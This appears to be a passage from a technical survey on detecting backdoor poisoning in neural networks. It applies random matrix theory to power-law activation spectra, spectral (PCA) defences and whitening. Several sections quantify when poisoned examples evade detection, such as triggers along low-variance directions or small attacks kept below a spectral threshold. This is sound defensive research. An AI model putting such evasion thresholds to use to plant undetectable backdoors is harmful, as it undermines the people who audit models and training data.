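Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*. They trained a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a small residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they computed the covariance of the activations over all 50,000 training images and plotted the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank. A power law appears on this plot as a straight line with slope −a. They fitted the line over ranks 11 to 200 because in trained networks the first few eigenvalues mostly reflect the differences between the ten class means.

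The images themselves have an exponent of 1.35 over these ranks. After training, the layers had these exponents:

| Network | Flattest intermediate layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| CNN | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

The straight line fits every layer closely, with R² of at least 0.977. Before training, the exponents mostly lay between about 1 and 1.4, so training flattened the spectra in the middle of each network and steepened those at the end. The exponents before training are close to that of the images, which Paquette and colleagues explain by proving a simplified case. They show that one random layer with a polynomial activation preserves the exponent of Gaussian input data, apart from logarithmic factors.

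*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) gives a second vision result, on larger images. It reports an exponent of 1.013 for a model trained on ImageNet without labels, measured on 24,000 randomly chosen images. The corresponding spectrum is close to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the main example below.

### Spectra measured in language models

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied two open families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They took the last layer's representation of the final token in each of 15,000 pieces of web text and found that the eigenvalues again follow a power law. The exponent moved up and down during training as variance first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread over many, and later concentrated again. Intermediate layers went through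 the same sequence. Further fine-tuning on example answers lowered the exponent, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check raised it. A defender therefore can't assume that an exponent measured on one version of a model holds for the next.

Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations of Pythia-1B, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, about what guessing among four options would give. The model evidently relies on many low-variance directions. A trigger that changes the model's output could plausibly act through those directions too, although Li and colleagues did not test backdoors.

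*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same power-law form for the activations inside the feed-forward layers of language models. It describes a sharp transition near an exponent of 1.2, below which at least half of the directions are needed to account for 80% of the variance. A power-law spectrum doesn't change that sharply. With an exponent of 1 and 3,072 dimensions, the first 549 directions (18%) account for 80% of the variance, and half of the directions are needed only when the exponent falls to about 0.7.

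### How well established the power law is

Ranks 11 to 200 span little more than a factor of ten. A straight line over such a short range shows that the decay is smooth and gives its average rate, but other smooth curves would fit nearly as well. Paquette and colleagues warn that the slope depends on the range. For the CIFAR-10 images, they report a slope of 1.29 over ranks 1 to 100 and 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200.

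Some spectra clearly depart from a single power law. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) finds two exponents, one for the leading ranks and one for the rest, in each of the three hidden layers of a trained network. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) offer a mechanism in *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*. They exactly solve the training dynamics of a wide two-layer linear network whose inputs and target function both have power-law spectra. The network learns the high-variance directions first, so at any moment different ranks are at different stages of learning. If the input and target exponents are both 1, the local exponent rises towards 4 in directions that the network has just begun to learn and then settles at 2 or 1.5, while the highest ranks stay at 1. In a network whose representations hardly change during training, the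 exponent hardly changes either. Their simulations of nonlinear networks show similar shifts.

*RankMe* (2022) finds that the assumptions behind a popular power-law measure fail for self-supervised embeddings. But the poison-detection argument below needs only a smooth decay, not an exact power law, as long as the relative gap between neighbouring eigenvalues near rank j is about a/j.

### Whether it holds within one class

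A poison detector works on one label at a time, but none of these measurements covers a single class. The CIFAR-10 results still constrain the class covariances. The covariance of all the images is the average of the ten class covariances plus the covariance of the ten class means, which adds variance in at most nine directions. The jth eigenvalue of the average class covariance therefore lies between the jth and (j+9)th eigenvalues of the pooled covariance. Over most of the fitted range, the eigenvalues of the average class covariance decay at nearly the same rate as those of the pooled covariance.

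Each class's covariance makes up a tenth of the average, so its jth eigenvalue can be at most ten times the jth pooled eigenvalue, but it can be much smaller, and the class's spectrum can follow a different curve. The singular values that Tran and colleagues published for clean classes suggest a flatter start than 1/j, though three values per class are little evidence about the next two hundred. After squaring, the ratios of the second and third values to the first are 0.87 and 0.66 for birds and 0.77 and 0.75 for cats, whereas 1/j would give 0.50 and 0.33.

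The evidence that variances within a class are very uneven is firmer. Hayase and colleagues studied the representations of a single label. They traced a failure of the PCA defence to uneven clean variance, and the same failure recurred under most of the attacks they tried. A power law within a class is therefore a reasonable model, but it is extrapolated from pooled data.

### Uneven eigenvalues and extreme examples

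Writers on this subject use "heavy-tailed" for two separate properties. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, a few directions have far more variance than the rest. In heavy-tailed samples, individual examples sometimes take values many standard deviations from the mean.

A heavy-tailed spectrum and extreme outliers can each occur without the other. Gaussian data with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a heavy-tailed spectrum, but examples five standard deviations from the mean are extremely rare in every direction. Data with variance 1 in every direction can still contain extreme outliers. In a small demonstration, Paquette and colleagues kept the covariance of the inputs fixed and drew the coordinates from a Gaussian distribution, from random signs, or from a Student distribution with heavier tails. After a random layer with ReLU activation, the three spectra agreed to within a few percent.

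Extreme examples cause separate problems, mainly by distorting estimates of the clean covariance. Hayase and colleagues suspect that some directions of real representations contain such examples. The rest of this section covers only the spectrum.

### Hiding without sampling noise

Suppose first that the defender knows the covariance of the poisoned data exactly. Write sⱼ and uⱼ for the clean eigenvalues and eigenvectors and v for the unit vector along the poison's shift Δ. An eigenvector w of the poisoned covariance Σ + θvvᵀ, with eigenvalue ℓ, satisfies

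(ℓI − Σ)w = θ(v·w)v.

So w is proportional to (ℓI − Σ)⁻¹v. Taking the inner product of both sides with v, after inverting, gives the secular equation used earlier for the three-level example:

1 = θ Σⱼ (uⱼ·v)²/(ℓ − sⱼ).

As ℓ rises from one clean eigenvalue to the next, the right-hand side falls from plus infinity to minus infinity, so it equals 1 exactly once on the way. Above the largest clean eigenvalue, it falls from infinity to zero and equals 1 once more. The poisoned eigenvalues therefore interlace with the clean ones, with one in each gap and one above s₁. (If v has no component along some uⱼ, that eigenvalue simply stays where it was.)

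Interlacing limits how far a weak poison can move the eigenvalues. Their upward shifts add up to θ, and each eigenvalue except the largest can rise no further than the next clean eigenvalue above it. When the gaps between clean eigenvalues are narrow and v has components along many clean directions, the poison raises many eigenvalues by part of a gap each, and the resulting spectrum looks like a slightly different clean one.

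The eigenvectors change as well. The component of w along uⱼ is proportional to (uⱼ·v)/(ℓ − sⱼ), so the clean directions whose variance is closest to ℓ dominate it. The squared overlap between w and the poison's direction is

1 / ( θ² Σⱼ (uⱼ·v)²/(ℓ − sⱼ)² ).

The two-dimensional cloud from the start, with variances 8 and 2, shows the mixing. If we add poison with θ = 4 along a direction halfway between the two axes, the secular equation becomes ℓ² − 14ℓ + 36 = 0, with solutions 10.6 and 3.4. The top eigenvector is closer to the clean data's long axis (17 degrees away) than to the poison's direction (28 degrees away).

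The mixing is much worse with a power law. Suppose sⱼ = 1/j and Δ is spread evenly over the first 100 clean directions, with 125 poisoned examples, 5,000 clean ones and θ = 0.05. The Mahalanobis separation D, the distance between the poisoned and clean means in clean standard deviations (D² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), is then about 10. Two Gaussian groups that far apart hardly overlap when projected onto the best direction.

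Still, no single eigenvector aligns closely with Δ. Solving the secular equation approximately gives a squared overlap of about 1% between Δ and the top eigenvector. Along that eigenvector, the poisoned mean moves by roughly 0.15, while clean examples have a standard deviation of 1. The squared overlap is largest around the 13th eigenvector, where it is only about 9%. More data would not help, because the calculation already excludes sampling noise. The first 20 eigenvectors together contain more than four fifths of Δ, but a detector that scores examples along one eigenvector at a time will miss it.

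### How many clean eigenvalues stand apart

A finite sample blurs neighbouring eigenvalues together, and the slope of the spike map indicates when. Putting the actual clean eigenvalues into the map, as Jiang and Bai recommend, gives

ψₙ′(ℓ) = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ²/(ℓ − sⱼ)².

If the slope is positive, a spike at ℓ has a separate sample eigenvalue. The counts below come from applying this rule to a power law, which is an approximation made for this example, not a published theorem.

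For sⱼ = 1/j it helps to measure eigenvalues on the scale of ranks by writing ℓ = 1/x. A value of x = 22.5 then means a position about halfway between the 22nd and 23rd clean eigenvalues. Each term of the sum becomes x²/(j − x)², so

ψₙ′ = 1 − (x²/n) Σⱼ 1/(j − x)².

The kth clean eigenvalue can itself be treated as a spike against all the others. Its neighbours lie 1, 2, 3, … ranks away on both sides, so the sum is close to 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/3 ≈ 3.29, and the slope is positive if 3.29k² < n. For n = 5,000, the limit is k ≈ 39. With the exact sum over 4,096 dimensions, k² times the sum is 4,964 at k = 39 and 5,223 at k = 40, so the slope is positive for the 39th clean eigenvalue but not for the 40th.

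About 39 clean eigenvalues are therefore natural outliers, meaning large sample eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest even without poisoning. Together they hold 48% of the clean variance. A defender who treated every separate eigenvalue as a sign of poison would get about 39 false alarms from this clean class.

An extra eigenvalue in the middle of a gap is closer to its neighbours than a clean one is. They are 1/2, 3/2, 5/2, … ranks away, and the sum is close to π² ≈ 9.87. The slope is then positive only if 9.87x² < n, which gives x < 22.5. The exact values of the left side are 4,973 at x = 22.5 and 5,426 at x = 23.5, so the gap between ranks 22 and 23 is the last one in which the sample can resolve an extra eigenvalue. The value at 22.5 is only slightly below n = 5,000, but including the 125 poisoned examples raises n to 5,125 and leaves both counts unchanged.

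Both limits grow with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples would roughly double them, to 78 natural outliers and a last usable gap near rank 45.

Neither limit is sharp in practice. For Gaussian data, a well-separated sample eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about √(2/n) times its value, or 2% here. The relative spacing between neighbouring clean eigenvalues is about 4% near rank 22 and 2.5% near rank 39, so random fluctuations there are comparable in size to the gaps.

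### Poison along a weak clean direction

Now place the whole of Δ along the 60th clean direction, which has variance 1/60, again with 125 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples. Since v is itself a clean eigenvector, no mixing occurs in the population. The poison raises one eigenvalue and leaves the rest alone:

ℓ = (1 + 0.0238 D²)/60.

As D grows, this eigenvalue rises past the 59 clean eigenvalues above it. Its position on the rank scale is x = 60/(1 + 0.0238D²), which must fall to 22.5 before the eigenvalue can be resolved from a sample. This requires D ≈ 8.4. To become the largest eigenvalue, it needs ℓ > 1, or D ≈ 50.

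The gap between the two distances is the range in which the PCA defence fails although an eigenvector of the poison exists. The table gives the position of the poison at several distances, chosen so that it falls in the middle of a gap, with the squared overlap from the formula ℓψ′(ℓ)/ψ(ℓ):

| D | Clean eigenvalues above the poison | Squared overlap with Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 22 | 0.03 |
| 10.1 | 17 | 0.41 |
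| 14.1 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 40.5 | 1 | 0.99 |

At D = 8.4 the eigenvector is useless, even though a cut-off halfway between the two means along the correct direction would misclassify only about one Gaussian example in 75,000. At D = 14.1, the 11th eigenvector is a good estimate of the poison's direction, but a defender who looks only at the first eigenvector sees clean variation.

Between these points, as in the three-level example, a stronger poison can be harder to isolate. Raising D from 10.1 to 10.3 moves the poison's variance from the middle of a gap between clean variances to almost exactly that of the 17th clean direction. The sample eigenvectors are then arbitrary mixtures of the poison direction and that clean direction. Unlike in the three-level example, this happens repeatedly as D increases, because the poison's variance passes that of one clean direction after another.

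When D is above about 8.4 and not near one of these coincidences, the first 40 or so eigenvectors would include the poison's, but a defender inspecting them would see it mixed in with those of the natural outliers.

The clean exponent affects the two distances very differently. Repeating the calculation for sⱼ = j^(−a), with 5,125 examples in total and the poison still along direction 60, gives:

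| Exponent a | Natural outliers | Last gap that resolves an extra eigenvalue | D to be resolved | D to rank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 10–11 | 7.6 | 17 |
| 1 | 39 | 22–23 | 8.4 | 50 |
| 1.4 | 55 | 31–32 | 7.8 | 114 |

With a steeper spectrum, the distance needed for a separate eigenvalue hardly changes, because wider relative gaps between eigenvalues offset the larger rise in variance needed from rank 60. The distance needed to rank first rises almost sevenfold, because the top clean variance is now far larger than the clean variance along the poison's direction.

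These figures suggest that the PCA defence would work worst on the last layers that Paquette and colleagues measured, which have exponents of 1.4 to 1.5, and better on the middle layers of ResNet-20, whose spectra are flat. This assumes that the trigger moves the representation by the same number of clean standard deviations in every layer. The trigger may well have a weaker effect in the middle layers, so finding the best layer would require measurements on poisoned models.

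### What the theorems cover

A power law violates the assumptions of Bai and Yao, such as bounded eigenvalues and a fixed number of spikes, under either natural scaling of the variances. If the variances stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... as the dimension p grows, nearly all of them approach zero. H then puts all its mass at zero, and every clean eigenvalue of fixed rank counts as a spike, so the number of spikes is unbounded. Multiplying every variance by p avoids this, because the fraction of eigenvalues above a value t then converges to 1/t. But H now extends from 1 to infinity, so no spike can lie above it.

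On this second scale the largest eigenvalue grows without bound. Merlevède, Najim and Tian (2018), in *Unbounded largest eigenvalue of large sample covariance matrices*, treat this case, for data that need not be Gaussian. They show that the ratio of the largest sample eigenvalue to the largest population eigenvalue converges to 1. For the fluctuations, they also require the second population eigenvalue to stay below a fixed fraction of the first, as it does in a power law, where the fraction is 2^(−a). The data must be Gaussian, or the top direction must form a block of its own. Under these conditions,

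(largest sample eigenvalue)/s₁ ≈ 1 + (1/n) Σ sⱼ/(s₁ − sⱼ), with the sum over j ≥ 2,

and for Gaussian data the random error around this value has a standard deviation of √(2/n).

The finite-sample spike map gives the same correction as this formula at ℓ = s₁, which supports using the map for a power law, at least for the largest eigenvalue. For sⱼ = 1/j and n = 5,000, the correction is 0.18%, far below the 2% standard deviation, so the first natural outlier appears in the sample at close to its true size. However, the theorem covers only the largest eigenvalue, and poison of moderate strength lies further down the spectrum.

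Some results cover several large eigenvalues at once when the spikes diverge, meaning that they grow with the dimension. *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Fan and Wang, 2015) assumes more dimensions than samples and a fixed number of spikes above a bounded base. The sample eigenvalue of a spike ℓ is then too large by a factor of about 1 + c̄p/(nℓ), where c̄ is the average base variance, and the errors of different spikes are independent in the limit. The sample eigenvalue therefore has almost no bias when ℓ is much larger than c̄p/n. The paper also reports that Shen and co-authors had earlier found a squared overlap of 1/(1 + p/(nℓ)) for Gaussian data with all base variances equal to 1.

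Fan and Wang also require each spike to exceed the next by at least a fixed proportion. In the 1/j spectrum, the gap between the jth eigenvalue and the next is 1/(j + 1) of the jth eigenvalue, which is 50% at rank 1, 9% at rank 10 and about 4% at rank 22. The number of natural outliers also grows with the sample size instead of staying fixed. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to the first few clean eigenvalues, but become a poor one near the rank where the sample stops resolving extra eigenvalues.

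Beyond that rank, the useful results describe eigenvectors of the bulk. Lin and Pan (2024) note in *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* that little work covers individual sample eigenvectors under a general covariance. They prove limits, with rates of convergence, for every sample eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. These limits give an estimate of the true variance along a sample eigenvector from the sample eigenvalues alone, without resolving any single population direction. If the data are poisoned, that variance includes the poison's contribution, and the estimate does not separate it from the clean part.

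A simulation would test the counts of 39 and 22 more directly than any of these theorems. It would draw Gaussian data with a 1/j spectrum, plant poison at a known distance along direction 60, and record how often a single sample eigenvector identifies that direction. A defender could run the same check with a measured clean spectrum and the actual number of examples.

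## What whitening gains and what it costs

A defender who knew the clean covariance could use it to whiten the data, which would set every clean eigenvalue to 1, including the large natural ones. Any variance above 1 would then have to come from poison.

### Whitening with the true covariance

Subtract the mean from every representation and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). The clean covariance becomes Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I, and the poison's shift Δ becomes δ = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The squared length of δ is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, which is D², the squared Mahalanobis separation. The covariance of the whole mixture, Σ + π(1−π)ΔΔᵀ, therefore turns into

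I + π(1−π)δδᵀ.

This is the identity plus a single spike, ℓ = 1 + q, where q = π(1−π)D² is the spike strength after whitening. The simple threshold 1 + √y applies again, so the poison produces a separate top eigenvalue when

π(1−π)D² > √y.

The condition no longer depends on the clean spectrum. With 125 poisoned examples, 5,000 clean ones and 4,096 dimensions, detection still requires D ≈ 6.1, but this now holds for any invertible Σ.

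*Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* (Leeb and Romanov, 2018) derives this threshold for whitening with a known noise covariance. Its theorem covers any fixed low-rank pattern added to Gaussian noise, including a shift in a few examples.

They also give a limit for the scores. Above the threshold, the squared correlation between the examples' scores on the top eigenvector and the true signal values converges to

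(1 − y/q²) / (1 + 1/q).

For poison, the signal values only record which examples are poisoned. If the scores of two groups lie d standard deviations apart, their squared correlation with group membership is π(1−π)d²/(1 + π(1−π)d²). Equating the two expressions gives

d² = D² × (squared overlap).

A poor eigenvector reduces the separation between the groups by a predictable factor. This result already accounts for the defender fitting the eigenvector to the same examples it scores.

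The Mahalanobis size of a trigger also matters to the attacker. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a model of a single neuron trained on two Gaussian classes, after an attacker has shifted a fraction π of one class by α along a unit vector v and relabelled those examples. The trigger acts only through its whitened length αT, where T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. (The paper describes T as large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, but by the formula T is large where they vary little.) If the neuron is linear, success depends on πα²T², which is almost exactly the trigger's contribution to q. An attacker who cuts the number of poisons by a factor of 100 must then make the trigger ten times stronger to compensate, which leaves q the same.

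If the neuron can also learn a quadratic feature, success depends on πα⁴ instead. The same cut in π then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger, and the trigger's contribution to q falls tenfold. Small attacks on networks that learn features could therefore stay below a fixed spectral threshold even after ideal whitening. But the model describes shifts in the input, while a defender examines representations, where training may have amplified the trigger.

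### The three-level example before and after

In the example from Bai and Yao, a third of the clean variances equal 1, a third equal 4 and a third equal 10, with y = 0.3. After whitening, poison along a direction with clean variance t has q = θ/t, so detecting it requires θ > t√0.3. The table compares this threshold with the spike strength needed to detect the poison from the largest eigenvalue of the raw data. The last two columns convert both thresholds to D for a poison share of 2%, or 40 examples in 2,000.

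| Direction of Δ | θ, raw | θ, whitened | D, raw | D, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 12.19 | 0.55 | 24.9 | 5.3 |
| Variance 4 | 9.19 | 2.19 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Variance 10 | 3.19 | 5.48 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Spread evenly over all | 5.95 | 1.22 | 11.7 | 5.3 |

Whitening makes the required D the same in every direction. It lowers the required spike strength by a factor of 22 for poison along a variance-1 direction and raises it by about 70% for poison along a variance-10 direction.

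Whitening can hurt detection because it amplifies the noise in low-variance directions. In the raw data, a spike just above 10 is obscured mainly by noise in the clean directions of variance 10, which are a third of the total. If the other directions had no variance, the aspect ratio would in effect be 0.1, and the threshold would be 10√0.1 = 3.16, close to the true 3.19. Whitening raises the other two thirds to the same noise level, which increases the threshold to 10√0.3 = 5.48.

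When θ = 5 along a direction with clean variance 10, the raw spike is 15. Its eigenvector has a squared overlap of 0.47 with Δ, and the two groups' scores lie about 3.5 clean standard deviations apart. After whitening, q is 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.55, so the top eigenvector carries no information about the poison.

The inner gap gives raw data another small advantage. Poison along a variance-1 direction produces a separate eigenvalue in raw data from θ ≈ 0.40, but in whitened data only from 0.55. This is again because a spike in the gap has to stand out mostly from the third of directions that have variance 1. But the raw eigenvalue is far down the ranking, whereas the whitened one ranks first at every strength above 0.55.

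Whitening helps a lot when the poison is strong and lies in a direction with low clean variance. At θ = 14 along a variance-1 direction, D is 26.7. Whitening raises the squared overlap from 0.47 to 0.98, and the separation between the groups' scores from about 8 clean standard deviations to about 26. The separation grows because the eigenvector is more accurate and because its remaining error no longer picks up clean variance of 10.

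Whitening also simplifies the spectrum when Δ doesn't lie along a clean eigenvector. With θ = 15 spread evenly over all directions, the poison produces two outlying eigenvalues in the raw data, one in the inner gap at 1.60 and one above the bulk at 23.5. A defender who counted outliers might conclude that there were two triggers. Ding and Yang (2019), in *Spiked Separable Covariance Matrices and Principal Components*, construct a case to show that adding one direction of variance can produce two outlying eigenvalues. They also note that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of such a sum have no simple general relation to those of its parts. After whitening, one shift produces one spike, here with a sample eigenvalue of about 8.1 and a squared overlap of 0.95.

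### Whitening in PCA with uneven noise

Statisticians face the same choice when they look for a weak signal in noise whose variance differs between variables. A standard form of weighted PCA divides each variable by its noise standard deviation before applying PCA. Leeb and Romanov prove that this whitening improves the estimated principal components for generic signals and increases a natural signal-to-noise ratio.

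The three-level example shows how this can be true even though whitening sometimes hurts. Before whitening, the average noise variance is 5, so the ratio of the signal's variance to the average noise variance is θ/5, or 0.2θ. After whitening, the noise variance is 1 and a signal spread evenly over all directions has variance θ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/10)/3, or 0.45θ, so the ratio more than doubles. Whitening never lowers this ratio for an evenly spread signal, because the average of the reciprocals of a set of variances is never below the reciprocal of their average. It can lower the ratio for a signal concentrated in the noisiest directions, as the variance-10 row shows.

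A backdoor trigger isn't a random direction and may not behave like one. The evidence that it usually avoids the noisiest directions is empirical and comes from failures of the PCA defence that Hayase and colleagues traced to poison in low-variance directions.

Leeb and Romanov undo the whitening after finding the eigenvector because they want to recover the signal in its original units. This reduces accuracy somewhat when the signal lies in a low-noise direction, because the error is spread evenly in the whitened data and the inverse transformation enlarges the part in noisy directions. At θ = 14 along a variance-1 direction, their formula gives a squared overlap of 0.98 before the inverse transformation and 0.90 after it. A poison detector can avoid this loss by scoring the examples while they are still whitened.

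These results also hold with an estimated covariance if the estimate's largest error in any direction tends to zero as the data grow. For a sample covariance, this requires far more clean examples than dimensions. When the two numbers are comparable, the threshold must account for the estimation error.

### Power-law clean data

In the power-law example with clean variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, 125 poisoned examples shifted along the 60th direction produced a separate raw eigenvalue only when D reached about 8.4. That eigenvalue ranked first only when D reached about 50.

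Suppose the defender keeps the first 100 clean directions and whitens them with their true variances. The aspect ratio is then 100/5,125, or 0.0195, and the threshold for q is 0.140. This requires D ≈ 2.4 for poison along any of the 100 directions or any combination of them. The earlier poison, whose shift was spread evenly over these directions, had D ≈ 10, and no single raw eigenvector had a squared overlap with it above about 0.09. After whitening, the top eigenvector has a squared overlap of 0.99 with it.

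A separate eigenvalue is only a start, since the defender must still decide which examples to remove. Assume Gaussian groups, and suppose the defender discards the 187 examples with the highest squared scores, 1.5 times the number of poisons. From the formula for d, the results in 100 whitened dimensions are roughly these:

| D | Squared overlap | Separation of the scores, d | Poisons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
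| 3 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 4.8 | 98% |

The poison becomes removable soon after it becomes detectable.

Part of the improvement comes from dropping 3,996 directions rather than from whitening. If the defender whitens all 4,096, the required D is 6.1, because the threshold for D grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. But dropping directions can also remove the poison. If the defender kept only the first 100 clean directions, poison along the 600th would be lost. If the defender instead kept the 100 directions with the most variance in the poisoned data, the poison would have to raise the variance along its direction from 1/600 to above 1/100 to be included, which takes D ≈ 14.5 even without sampling noise. Whitening all the directions with the true covariance would detect such a poison at a much smaller D.

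### Why whitening with all the data fails

The defender does not have the true clean covariance, and the obvious substitute is the covariance of all the examples with the label, M = Σ + π(1−π)ΔΔᵀ. Whitening with M makes the mixture covariance M^(−1/2) M M^(−1/2) = I, whatever the poison. This removes the spike, and PCA can't single out a direction because the variance is the same in all of them. The same happens with a finite sample, since whitening the data with its own sample covariance makes the sample covariance of the result exactly the identity.

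The standard formula for inverting a matrix plus one direction of variance shows what becomes of the shift. It gives

M⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − π(1−π) Σ⁻¹ΔΔᵀΣ⁻¹ / (1 + π(1−π)D²).

Multiplying by Δᵀ on the left and Δ on the right, the squared distance between the two means after whitening is

ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ = D² / (1 + π(1−π)D²).

The squared distance between the whitened means never exceeds 1/(π(1−π)), however large D becomes. With 125 poisons this limit is 42.0, so the means are at most 6.5 units apart. A stronger poison increases M along its own direction, and whitening then shrinks that direction in proportion.

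Whitening is reversible, so in principle it loses no information. The clean examples' standard deviation along the poison's direction shrinks as well, to 1/√(1 + q), and the means are still D clean standard deviations apart. But the defender can no longer find that direction from the covariance. The direction would still show up in higher moments such as skewness, because a small cluster sits far out on one side, but PCA doesn't use them.

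A score based only on means and covariances can still use the length of each whitened vector. On average, a poisoned example's squared length exceeds a clean one's by (1−2π)D²/(1 + q), which is about 28 at D = 10. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian example has a standard deviation of about 14, so this excess separates the two groups by two standard deviations. Scores along the right direction would separate them by nearly ten standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 90, and an excess of 28 is almost useless. Length therefore provides some signal, but a weak one. This fits the ablation by Hayase and colleagues, in which whitening with the ordinary sample covariance removed fewer of the pixel and periodic poisons than whitening with a robust estimate.

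An estimate that excludes only some of the poison falls between the two cases. Suppose that a fraction r of the poison's variance remains in the covariance used for whitening, so that the defender whitens with Σ + rπ(1−π)ΔΔᵀ. The remaining spike strength is then

(1 − r)q / (1 + rq),

which can't exceed (1 − r)/r. With r = 0.1 the ceiling is 9, and with r = 0.5 it is 1. In 100 dimensions, where the threshold is 0.14, removing half of the poison's contribution is enough to detect a poison with D ≈ 3.7 instead of 2.4. In 4,096 dimensions the threshold is 0.89, barely below the ceiling of 1, and the same half-cleaned estimate would require D ≈ 27. A defender who works in few dimensions can therefore tolerate a fairly crude estimate.

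### Whitening with a separate clean sample

Suppose the defender has m trusted clean examples in addition to the n suspicious ones, and uses the sample covariance Σ̂ of the clean set to whiten the suspicious set. If S is the sample covariance of the suspicious set, the covariance of the whitened data has the same eigenvalues as Σ̂⁻¹S. Statisticians call this product a Fisher matrix, and a spiked Fisher matrix when the two populations' covariances differ in only a few directions. Let p be the number of dimensions, c = p/n the aspect ratio of the suspicious set, and y′ = p/m that of the clean set. Σ̂ has an inverse only if y′ is below 1.

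Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, found the detection threshold for Gaussian data. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, proved it for data that need not be Gaussian, in a simpler form:

ℓ > (1 + √(c + y′ − cy′)) / (1 − y′).

This threshold does not depend on the clean covariance Σ either, because the errors in Σ̂ scale with Σ and whitening cancels that scaling. As the clean sample grows, y′ tends to 0 and the threshold returns to 1 + √c.

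The result can be checked in two steps with the tools from earlier sections. Work in coordinates in which the true clean covariance is the identity. The eigenvalues of Σ̂ then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with aspect ratio y′. Whitening with Σ̂ gives clean data whose true variances are the reciprocals of these eigenvalues, so the variances are uneven again. The poison's spike moves too. Measured against the covariance of the poisoned population, the clean population has one small eigenvalue, 1/ℓ, and all its others equal 1. The formula of Baik and Silverstein puts the corresponding sample eigenvalue at 1/ℓ − y′/(ℓ−1), and the reciprocal is the new population spike:

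L = ℓ(ℓ − 1) / (ℓ − 1 − y′ℓ).

The second step accounts for sampling noise in the suspicious data. Putting L and the uneven base variances into the spike map of Bai and Yao gives the limiting sample eigenvalue,

φ(ℓ) = ℓ(ℓ − 1 + c) / (ℓ − 1 − y′ℓ),

which is the formula of Wang and Yao. The threshold is the point above which φ increases. Setting its derivative to zero gives ℓ² − 2ℓ/(1−y′) + (1−c)/(1−y′) = 0, and the larger root is the threshold stated above.

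Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022), in *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*, give an equivalent condition on the whitened spike strength itself:

π(1−π)D² > (y′ + √(c + y′ − cy′)) / (1 − y′).

The table applies it to 5,000 suspicious examples and 5,000 separate clean ones. The values of D assume a poison share of 2.4%, as in the running example.

| Dimensions | Threshold for q, Σ known | Threshold for q, Σ estimated | D, Σ known | D, Σ estimated |
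|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.91 | 9.97 | 6.2 | 20.5 |

Estimating Σ raises the required spike strength only slightly in 100 dimensions, but elevenfold in 4,096. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is only about 0.009 when every true variance is 1, so whitening multiplies the data's variance in that direction by about 111. Clean data would have sample eigenvalues up to about 120 after whitening, compared with 3.6 if Σ were known, and the poison must stand out from this artificial variation.

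In 4,096 dimensions, increasing the clean sample to 10,000 examples would lower the required D from 20.5 to 9.8, and increasing it to 50,000 would lower D to 6.7, close to the value for a known covariance. Reducing the dimension has a similar effect without new data, provided that the reduction preserves the poison's direction.

Above the threshold, estimation error also reduces the separation between the groups' scores. Gavish and colleagues derive the limiting angles between the true and estimated singular vectors, which can be used to calculate this separation. At D = 10, the separation in 1,000 dimensions is 9.4 standard deviations with a known covariance and 7.2 with an estimated one. In 100 dimensions, it is 9.9 and 9.7. In 4,096 dimensions, a known covariance would give 8.0, but with an estimated one the poison is below the threshold and the top eigenvector does not find it.

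Gavish and colleagues use these angles for denoising. They whiten with the noise-only sample, shrink the singular values by an amount that accounts for the estimation error, and undo the whitening. With enough noise-only samples, their method recovers the signal more accurately than the best shrinkage that doesn't use those samples. In their experiments, the advantage was especially large in high dimensions with very uneven noise. That agrees with the calculation here only if the number of noise-only samples needed grows with the dimension, since at y′ = 0.82 whitening with the estimated noise covariance can easily do more harm than good.

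A signal below the threshold might still be detectable, because the theorem concerns only the position of the largest eigenvalues, and another statistic might use the rest of the spectrum. Gavish and colleagues cite a result that rules out consistent detection below the threshold, but it assumes identity noise covariance and a signal direction chosen uniformly at random. It would not apply to a defender who had some independent idea of the trigger's direction.

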